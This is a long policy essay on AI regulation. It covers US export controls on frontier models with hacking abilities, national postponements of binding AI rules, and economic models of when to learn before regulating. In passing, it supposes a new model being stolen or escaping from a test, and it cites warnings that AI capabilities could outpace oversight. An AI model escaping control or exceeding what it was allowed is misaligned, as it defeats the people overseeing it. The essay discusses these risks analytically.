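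Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and show attackers what the government worries about. But that doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. Conner worries that an administration could show favouritism, for example by secretly naming its own party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. The proposed remedy is a law that lets the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

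### The autumn argument about pace

By then, people inside the AI companies were calling for rules. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk supported the call.

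In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause. These would be ex ante rules, and some would apply at an earlier stage than the June order does, before a model exists.

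David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December 2026 Axios article. The suspicion is that established companies want rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. This worry is fair for any system of compulsory audits, but a law limited to frontier developers would spare most start-ups, and a waiting period would set back the leading companies most.

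A few weeks earlier, safety advocates had criticised Anthropic over a bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. They considered it weaker than the main bill in Congress. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic described the June evidence correctly, the directive against Fable 5 would have failed that test. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

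Trump's own position shifted. In September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", but on 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These statements are compatible if he wants the executive to control AI case by case without a general law, which is roughly what his administration had done since June.

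### Flexible or arbitrary

Supporters of waiting can claim this episode as a success. The government left developers alone while the danger was mostly hypothetical. Once a model with serious hacking ability appeared, the government had an order in place within two months and stopped a release ten days after that. It lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, when it had the assurances it wanted. By Collingridge's standard, this was a correctable decision. An early law might have done worse, for example if it had defined dangerous models by a threshold for the computing power used to train them. A contributor to Tech Policy Press notes that developers can stay under such a threshold, or add new abilities after training at little cost.

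Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who argues for "permissionless innovation" (the freedom to try new technologies without asking first), complains of arbitrary, ad hoc governance. People with different politics share the complaint. The free-market James Madison Institute had warned that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. By late June, some in the industry were wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

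Improvising may even have hurt the goal the Action Plan put first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI, while Washington wants allies to buy American. Nobody has shown that either effect was large, and the June controls were brief. Still, if the government had published the same restrictions as a rule, customers would have known in advance when they might lose a service.

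The government could also act quickly because Congress had passed the export-control law long before, and CAISI had gained some expertise from the early access to models that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it since 2024. Both withdrawn models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so they were easy to switch off. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model in the same way, because anyone can download it and keep a copy. A review before release is therefore the government's only chance to act before copies spread. But officials told companies at the August meeting that the framework would not cover open models for now, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

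## Which other governments have postponed binding AI rules?

Outside China and the United States, governments have put off binding AI rules in several ways. Some never wrote a law, Canada let a bill lapse, and South Korea passed a law but suspended the fines. The European Union passed its rules and then delayed some of them.

| | Capability goal | Binding rule put off | Until when | What would restart it |
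|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Twentyfold computing capacity by 2030 | Duties for developers of the most powerful models | No date | A bill, which ministers want to follow international agreement |
| Japan | To be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | Duties and penalties for developers of large models | No date | A new law |
| India | Shared computing power and home-grown models | A general AI law | No date | Risks that existing law cannot handle |
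| South Korea | To be one of the top three AI powers | Fines under the AI Basic Act | January 2027 at the earliest | The end of the grace period |
| Canada | A larger AI industry and wider use of AI | The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | No date; the bill lapsed in January 2025 | A new bill |
| European Union | To triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years | Rules for high-risk AI | December 2027 and August 2028 | Nothing more; the dates are law |

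Only South Korea and the EU can give dates for their postponed rules to take effect, because they delayed parts of laws they had already passed. The other four have put off passing a law, so a later government would have to start by introducing a bill.

### Britain's changing reasons

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply, such as fairness and accountability, but no new legal powers. Ministers feared that rigid legal requirements would hold back innovation. After an initial period, when parliamentary time allowed, they expected to pass a law requiring regulators to take account of the principles. The duty would have applied to regulators rather than developers, and the Conservatives left office in July 2024 without enacting it.

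Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In government, the party reduced this to an undated promise in the King's Speech. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI law. Business Quarter reported that the government's reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators.

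Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, described the risks in much stronger terms. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

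The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Two of these, incident reporting and independent checks, are also on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of gaps in British law. The committee wants Parliament to fill those gaps, whereas Burnham hopes to start with an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. He accepted that governments might have to start work on safeguards sooner.

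On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave another reason to wait. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models because rules that Britain adopted alone could restrict its access to foreign technology. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quoted him as saying that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass".

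British ministers have now given three reasons for delaying binding AI rules, each of which would justify a different length of delay. If early law would stifle innovation, Parliament could act once regulators had gained some experience. If international principles must come first, the delay would naturally end with the 2027 summit. Reynolds's reason could apply for as long as the leading developers are foreign, which may be indefinitely.

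Some evidence supports the worry about access. In 2024 Meta kept new models that could handle images out of the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code of practice that accompanies the EU's binding rules for general-purpose models. Britain is a smaller market, so companies might be more willing to leave it. It can also lose access without passing any law, as it did under the American export controls of June 2026.

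The Commons committee also noted that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction, but it still recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The government's own cyber bill is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's argument, because the clause that ministers tabled in October would give them powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, as Smith reported.

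### Guidance in Japan and India

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national basic plan, which the Cabinet adopted that December. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance, but the act has no penalties. In February 2024, a project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party had outlined stricter rules, with legal duties and penalties for developers of the most powerful models.

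Guidance may be enough for companies that depend on good relations with Japanese ministries, but it gives the government little power over a company that refuses to cooperate, particularly a foreign one.

India's electronics ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025, with "innovation over restraint" as one of seven principles. The committee that drafted them concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing laws, including those on information technology and data protection, could deal with many risks. The action plan lists new laws as a long-term step, to be taken in response to emerging risks and capabilities. This is closer to a trigger for legislation than anything in the British plan, but the guidelines do not define how serious a risk would have to be to prompt a new law.

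India has no general AI law, but it has made some narrow rules. In February 2026 the government amended its internet rules to require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video, about a year after China adopted its own labelling measures.

### A law without fines and a bill that lapsed

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to fine anyone under it for at least a year. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have extra safety duties.

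Until the fines begin, the Korean act works like detailed official guidance. It has some advantages over guidance alone, because companies know what the duties will be and officials can clarify vague definitions before anyone is fined for misunderstanding them. The end of the grace period may not change much for large companies, however, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small fraction of California's maximum.

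Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a bill that would also have reformed privacy law. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with heavy fines for violations. Critics objected that it left central questions, including which systems counted as high-impact, to later regulations. The bill lapsed in committee when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

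Canada's proposed AI act lapsed because of the parliamentary calendar, not a government decision to put capability first. The delay became more deliberate in June 2025, when Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and would concentrate on economic benefits. The government published a national AI strategy in June 2026, but a strategy cannot bind developers, so duties like those in the lapsed act would need a new bill.

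### Europe's rules came first

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. Most of the other rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, including those for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, were due to apply from 2 August 2027.

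Companies that provide high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The easiest way to show that a system meets them is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical document written by Europe's standards bodies, because authorities then presume that the system complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, requested these standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

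In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would apply the high-risk rules to listed uses such as hiring six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and to regulated products twelve months after. Even without that confirmation, the rules would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

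The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped this mechanism and kept only the latest dates. Companies can now plan for fixed dates, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions on 16 June. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. They delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for products.

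Europe postponed rules on particular uses of AI but kept the original timetable for the duties of general-purpose model developers. Britain has nearly the opposite gap, because its existing laws cover many uses but none deals specifically with frontier models.

Besides changing dates, the amendments weakened a duty on companies. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, though the Commission had proposed removing the duty from companies altogether. An online guide to the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, states that the EU rolled back nothing already in force, but this change is at least a small exception.

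Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers tools made for that purpose and tools that lack reasonable safeguards where such images are a foreseeable result. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban, which applied from 2 December 2026, about a year later. India and China also made early rules about fake images, which cause obvious harm and have fairly narrow remedies.

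### Competitiveness, or unfinished preparations?

The Commission gave two reasons for the delay. The first was competitiveness. It presented the proposal as part of a programme to strengthen the EU's economy and reduce the regulatory burden, and estimated that the amendments as a whole could save about €297 million to €433 million. The second was that Europe was not ready, because standards were late and several countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relies mainly on the second reason to explain the new dates, and adds that going ahead without these preparations would have raised companies' costs.

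Without standards or enforcers, a rule might have achieved as little as Britain's mill laws did before factory inspectors existed. But the EU's institutions and member states were responsible for much of the unfinished work. Member states had to appoint the authorities, and the Commission's proposal listed twelve sets of guidelines it was still preparing.

Some critics think the EU did too little. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are more cosmetic than real. On this view, the EU delayed the rules without fixing them, and companies will face much the same demands in 2027.

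Others worry about the people the rules were meant to protect. The Commission argued that the amendments would not alter the law's effect on fundamental rights, because they left the main requirements and the range of regulated systems unchanged. But a requirement that starts in December 2027 does not help a job applicant whom a biased system rejects early that year. The Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no options worth comparing. It published an analysis of the savings and other effects, but without a comparison of alternatives, it is unclear whether a shorter delay would have brought most of the same benefits.

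The delay may also have effects that last beyond 2027. A company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. If the cut-off moves with the start of the rules, companies get 16 more months to release systems under this exemption. Continual updates to AI products will probably limit the effect, because a significant design change ends the exemption.

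Europe may not be ready this time. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delays. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Another postponement would require a new law, which is a real obstacle, but the EU passed the last one in about eight months.

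### Innovation and regulation are not two camps

LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* describes a study which found that governments mix their aims for AI in too many ways to fit the usual American, European and Chinese types. The study used x.Machina, an open governance-mapping platform founded by Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers, to analyse the texts of national AI strategies. It covered what governments want AI to deliver, from economic growth to better public services, and how they plan to regulate it. The results also challenge the common practice of sorting countries by whether they favour innovation or regulation, with the United States at one end and Europe at the other.

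The cases above support this. Calling South Korea, the EU, India or Britain simply pro-innovation or pro-regulation would leave out much of its policy. South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers and has one of the few general AI laws in force. The EU has the strictest law of the six, and the Commission defended the amendments as a way to pursue "an AI-first approach safely". India's guidelines put innovation over restraint, but the country requires labels on synthetic media. Britain has no frontier AI law, but its AI Security Institute has tested dozens of frontier models.

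A text analysis of AI strategies measures only the priorities that governments write down. Britain's four guardrails and Europe's rules for general-purpose models share much of the same language about transparency and managing risk, but only the European rules carry fines. Finding out whether a government has postponed its safety rules also requires reading its laws and checking whether anyone can enforce them.

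## When does it pay to learn before regulating?

Most of the governments above gave practical reasons for postponing AI rules, such as late standards, foreign competition or the need for an international agreement. Another argument for waiting applies even without these problems. People may have to use a technology before anyone can tell which of its dangers are real, so a government that waits may write better rules. Economists have built simple models of this argument, and the results depend mostly on how people find out about a harm and whether they can undo what they have done.

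### The case for experience first

Adam Thierer is the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation, the principle that anyone who wants to stop a new technology or business model must make a strong case that it would cause serious harm. Courts and regulators deal with other problems as they arise, mostly under existing law on liability, contracts and consumer protection. The opposite approach, the precautionary principle, requires innovators to show that a product is safe before they release it.

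In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make a similar case for AI law. They think legislators are far more likely to act too rashly than to wait too long, because "the best policy emerges from learned experience".

Regulators who act early often target the wrong harm. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the EU's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act was over 100 pages long but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". Policymakers then worried mostly about discrimination and surveillance. The first American state laws, such as a 2019 Illinois law on using AI to assess video interviews, were even narrower. But EU lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models before they passed the act in 2024, so the slow legislative process helped in this case.

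Rules are also hard to repeal. Dickinson and Frazier observe that companies reorganise around a new statute, and that people who do compliance work gain a stake in keeping it. Mistakes in a large market's rules can also spread beyond that market. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and people only later understood how the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it harmed health. Dickinson and Frazier worry about AI laws that apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Legislators chose these thresholds to catch only the largest models, but many more models will pass them as computing gets cheaper.

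Finally, rules can delay or prevent useful products. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. This is good evidence that legal uncertainty discourages inventors. But because the threat in this case was lawsuits, it also weakens the case for replacing early rules with lawsuits.

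Dickinson and Frazier prefer lawsuits to statutes. Courts can apply old principles of defamation, negligence and defective design to AI, and each case brings out facts that no legislator could have predicted. Where a statute is unavoidable, they want it to have a sunset clause, so that it expires unless legislators renew it, and a sunrise clause, so that it takes effect only when the authorities can enforce it. The European Commission's first proposal for delaying the high-risk rules had something like a sunrise clause, which Parliament and the Council removed.

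Relying on courts is difficult because somebody has to suffer a loss and trace it to a company that can pay. That is realistic for a defamatory chatbot or a crashed car, but much less so for a harm that is spread over millions of people or too large for any company to compensate. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new systemic risks may need targeted, temporary laws.

### A law for digital tape

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a good example of a rule that technology soon overtook. In the late 1980s, shops began selling digital audio tape recorders, which let ordinary people make nearly perfect copies of music. The music industry saw the recorders as an existential threat, according to *I'm in love with my car and the digital audio recording device*, an article by the law firm FKKS. In the Congressional Record (1990), a member of the House of Representatives cited the industry's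 estimate that it was losing about $1.5 billion a year in sales to existing recording technology.

The act required digital audio recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies. Manufacturers and importers had to pay royalties on the recorders and on blank digital media, and in return the record companies gave up the right to sue people for copying music at home. The law review article *Digital Music Wars* (2000) describes the act as a compromise meant to profit both the electronics and recording industries.

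Few consumers bought the recorders, so the royalties were disappointing. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia brought out the Rio, a pocket-sized player for MP3 files. The record industry sued under the act and lost, because a federal appeals court held that the Rio did not meet the statute's definition of a digital recorder. Diamond therefore owed no royalties and did not have to build in copy controls. Within seven years of the act, music copying had moved to computers and the internet, where most of the act's provisions did not apply. The act stayed in force, and the title of the FKKS article suggests that lawyers were still arguing decades later about whether it covered devices built into cars.

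The episode supports the claims that early rules miss their target and then persist. It is weaker evidence that they block innovation, since Congress had defined recorders so narrowly that the law didn't cover the Rio. A broader definition, written to cover future technology, might have included it.

Congress also had a more flexible option. In 1987 the same House member had proposed requiring a copy-blocking scanner in every digital tape machine for only one year, to give Congress time to find a lasting solution. That requirement would have expired long before MP3s came into use.

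### What a trial is worth

Gans's model shows when it makes sense to adopt a technology in order to learn about it. In each of two periods, a planner chooses the share of the economy that will use AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The first-period share is x. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case full adoption also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner weights the second period relative to the first by a discount factor δ. In the example below, b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9.

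If the planner can learn nothing, the expected gain from full adoption in each period is b − μd. The planner therefore adopts AI if μ, the chance of harm, is below b/d, which is 25% here.

Now suppose that use reveals harm, which is called learning by doing. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals x. Full adoption settles the question for certain, whereas a trial in a tenth of the economy would reveal the harm only one time in ten. Suppose also that adoption is reversible, so the planner can drop AI as soon as the harm appears. Full adoption then yields b − μd in the first period. In the second, AI brings b if it turned out to be harmless, which has probability 1 − μ, and otherwise nothing. The total is

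b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), or about 0.39. (The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 0.61, but the payoff in Gans's own proof gives 0.39.) With a 35% chance of harm, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second. The early loss is the price of the information.

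If adoption is irreversible, the planner can expand the use of AI in the second period but cannot reduce it. A harm that appears can still keep the rest of the economy from adopting, so there is a reason to start with only part of it. Assuming that the planner moves to full adoption if no harm appears, the total payoff is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The second term is the value of the trial. The technology is harmful with probability μ, and if it is, the trial reveals this with probability x. The planner then spares the share of the economy outside the trial, 1 − x, a net loss of d − b. A trial in the whole economy has no value by this measure because it leaves nobody to spare.

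The best first step is to adopt AI in a share x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)] of the economy, up to a maximum of 1. Full adoption is now best only if μ is below b / [(1 + δ)d − δb], or about 0.15. If the chance of harm is 20%, the planner should start with about 69% of the economy. If μ is above about 0.29, even the best partial start is worse than never adopting AI. The 2024 draft puts this limit at 0.33 because it leaves out the comparison with adopting nothing.

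| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Use reveals harm, adoption reversible | Use reveals harm, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full adoption | Full adoption | Full adoption |
| 20% | Full adoption | Full adoption | Start with 69% |
| 27% | None | Full adoption | Start with 45% |
| 35% | None | Full adoption | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

The case for learning by doing is therefore strongest when adoption is easy to reverse. It also assumes that the planner withdraws a harmful technology at once. Real governments have to overcome resistance from the companies, workers and ministries that have come to depend on it. Suppose that AI stays in full use if the government fails to withdraw it. With a 35% chance of harm, full adoption is then worthwhile only if the government has at least an 80% chance of succeeding.

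Gans therefore recommends policies that make a trial easier to end. In a June commentary, Gans (2024) suggested institutional and infrastructure reforms to make AI adoption easier to reverse. Gans's paper also proposes funding several kinds of AI architecture, so that a regulator who discovers that the dominant kind is harmful has another to switch to.

### Learning without release

Testing and research can also reveal some harms without wide use of AI. Gans calls this lab learning. If adoption is reversible, lab learning gives the planner no reason to adopt AI earlier, because it produces the same evidence whether or not AI is adopted. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning can be a good reason to wait.

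Even a laboratory that would detect a harmful technology only half the time can be valuable when a release is hard to undo. Suppose the other numbers stay the same and adoption is irreversible. With a 20% chance of harm, waiting one period for the laboratory's results is worth 0.45, slightly more than the 0.43 from the best partial release. With a 35% chance of harm, waiting is worth about 0.11, whereas the planner who can learn only from use would give up on AI entirely. If adoption is reversible, release is the better way to learn in both cases.

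Gans doubts that laboratories can find many of the harms that worry people. A test can show what an AI tutor does to one pupil's essay, but the effect on schools depends on how pupils, teachers and examiners adapt to it. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that a pause is useful only if somebody can learn about the harms during it. This is a fair challenge to calls for a pause without a research programme.

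The answer depends on the harm, however. Effects on jobs, education and public debate are hard to study in a laboratory. It is easier to test before release whether a model can break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon, and the British and American governments both have institutes that do this. An open-weight model also cannot be recalled once it is released. The case for learning by doing is weakest for dangerous abilities like these, though testing them also carries some risk, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed.

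### Waiting while the evidence comes in

The best-known economic argument for going slowly also assumes lab learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Society learns about the risk as time passes without a disaster, at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology.

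The example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it strikes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each sector is between one and five times what the sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

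A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output from switching that year is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster that year. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow at an increasing pace as the risk falls. Full adoption across the economy should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

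A faster-improving technology spreads more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume that damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so a sector stuck with it suffers more each year. At their discount rate of 4% a year, permanent damage growing at 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage (1 divided by 0.014). If it grows at 3.8%, the multiple is 500. The benefits also last longer in present-value terms, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of their value. By the model's formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one, but the most dangerous sectors have to wait longer than they would with the slower one.

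These results are sensitive to the assumptions. The multiple of 500 is so large because the growth rate is very close to the discount rate. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting for the first few years gives up almost nothing. That assumption is hard to reconcile with AI systems that over a billion people already use. When the damage in a sector is smaller than the output from the new technology, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions, and the 40 and 60 years are best read as illustrations.

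Their argument about companies is more robust. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too soon. In one of their illustrations, a sector would do damage worth four times its output but bear only twice its output. Firms may also adopt uses of the technology in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so a dangerous use could be among the first adopted.

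A single tax on AI would slow adoption but would not change the order in which sectors adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. They prove that if firms ignore part of the damage, some version of this policy is always better than leaving them alone. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of a government that keeps AI out of nuclear plants until people have shown they can control it in less dangerous industries.

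A sandbox is nearly the reverse of capability-first sequencing. The government restricts dangerous uses at the start and relaxes the restrictions as the evidence improves. Both approaches involve learning, but if the government takes no further action, people stay protected under a sandbox and exposed under a capability-first plan.

### Rules for building AI

Both models concern the adoption of AI, but national plans mostly set goals for developing it, such as more computing capacity or better models. Development is harder to undo than adoption, because researchers still know how to build a diagnostic system after a hospital stops using it. A new model may also be dangerous before many people use it, if someone steals it or it escapes from a test.

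*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models this problem with a developer who learns about the technology privately while building it, through research that cannot be undone. The developer wants to push the technology further than the regulator wants, for example because others would bear part of the harm. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

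That policy charges developers a fixed fee to start, adds no further tax on research, and sets a hard limit on how far development may go. Below the limit, a developer is free to stop if it gets bad news. The limit guards against what the two economists call weak optimism. A long period without an accident can make a developer just confident enough to continue, even though the regulator would stop on the same evidence. Without the limit, the regulator's losses can grow without bound.

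A permanent limit would hold back a safe technology forever, so Koh and Sanguanmoo let the limit change as the regulator learns. Changes should depend only on what the regulator knows, not on the developer's assurances. A government that follows this approach needs expert staff from the beginning, before the rules arrive, because their knowledge determines when the limit can rise.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a compatible conclusion about releases. Taxing harm is not enough in their model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each believes. They propose that the regulator choose between an immediate release and a sandbox trial, then decide after a trial whether the system is released to the public or withdrawn. The regulator can still learn from experience, but it needs the power to require a trial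 and block a release before the evidence comes in. The British and American testing institutes lack that power.

### What changes in a race

None of these models includes a rival country. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised this objection when Acemoglu and Lensman first published their work. It argued that the case for speed is stronger if a rival has worse values and less reliable safety procedures, or if early adoption helps people learn. It also warned that a central regulator could push development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

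*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers to dominate some field of AI. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

Suppose the race is short, the prize is large and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives sooner, which makes up for the danger as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. Above that, everyone would be better off if all were safe. But an unsafe developer who races against a safe one takes the whole prize, so cutting corners still spreads as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%.

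Regulation helps between 33% and 78%, because it moves developers towards the safe behaviour they would all prefer but cannot reach alone. Above 78%, rules have no effect because developers are already careful. Below 33%, rules can do harm by slowing a race in which speed is worth the risk. The range in which rules help is wider with more than two competitors, because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners.

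In a long race, by contrast, the final prize is far away, so income from products along the way matters more, and developers who get caught being unsafe lose some of it. Safe behaviour then tends to spread without much help, sometimes further than is good for the group. If the risk is fairly low, looser monitoring can raise welfare in the model. A government would therefore need to know both the level of risk and the length of the race to tell whether a rule would help. Many forecasters now expect AI to match the best human researchers within a few years, which would make the short race the more relevant case.

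The 33% threshold is probably too high for real policy. In the model, the disaster hurts only the unsafe developer or, in an extension, the other racers. If it also hurt people who had no share in the prize, society would prefer safe development at a lower level of risk.

The regulator in the model also has authority over every racer, which no government has in a race between countries. A country that binds only its own developers may slow them down and let an unsafe rival win. This is the strongest form of American and British ministers' argument for waiting, but it only counts against acting alone. In the range where rules help, each country would gain from a rule that bound all of them. A government that cites the race as its reason to wait should therefore try to negotiate such a rule, unless it believes that the risk is low or that its rivals would break an agreement.

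## What is the case for setting norms early, and how much must be binding?

The economic models above focus mainly on what a government can learn by waiting, and less on how waiting affects the rules themselves. In the meantime, companies build, customers adapt and political alliances form. People who favour early norms argue that each of these makes the eventual rule more expensive or less likely.

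### How an early lead becomes permanent

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how this can leave an entire market using whichever option took a small early lead, even if it is the worse one. In the model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Half the buyers prefer one and half prefer the other, but every purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers.

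Suppose that hospitals are choosing between two AI diagnostic systems. One is fast but hard to audit, and the other is slower but easy to audit. Half the hospitals value the fast system at £10,000 and the auditable one at £6,000, and the other half value them the other way round. Each hospital that has already bought a system adds £500 to its value, because there are more trained staff and compatible programs. (Arthur gives only formulas, so these figures are invented.)

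At first, each hospital buys the system it naturally prefers. But once the fast system is more than eight hospitals ahead, its popularity is worth over £4,000, enough to win over the hospitals that would rather have the auditable one. Every later hospital then buys the fast system. The auditable system was equally likely to win this way. On average, one of them locks in the market after 81 purchases.

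A government that wants the auditable system to win could pay each new hospital just enough to choose it, until it leads by nine hospitals and no longer needs the subsidy. The total cost depends on when the payments start.

| Fast system's lead when payments start | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| None | £9,000 |
| 8 hospitals | £34,000 |
| 20 hospitals | £121,000 |
| 100 hospitals | £2.54 million |

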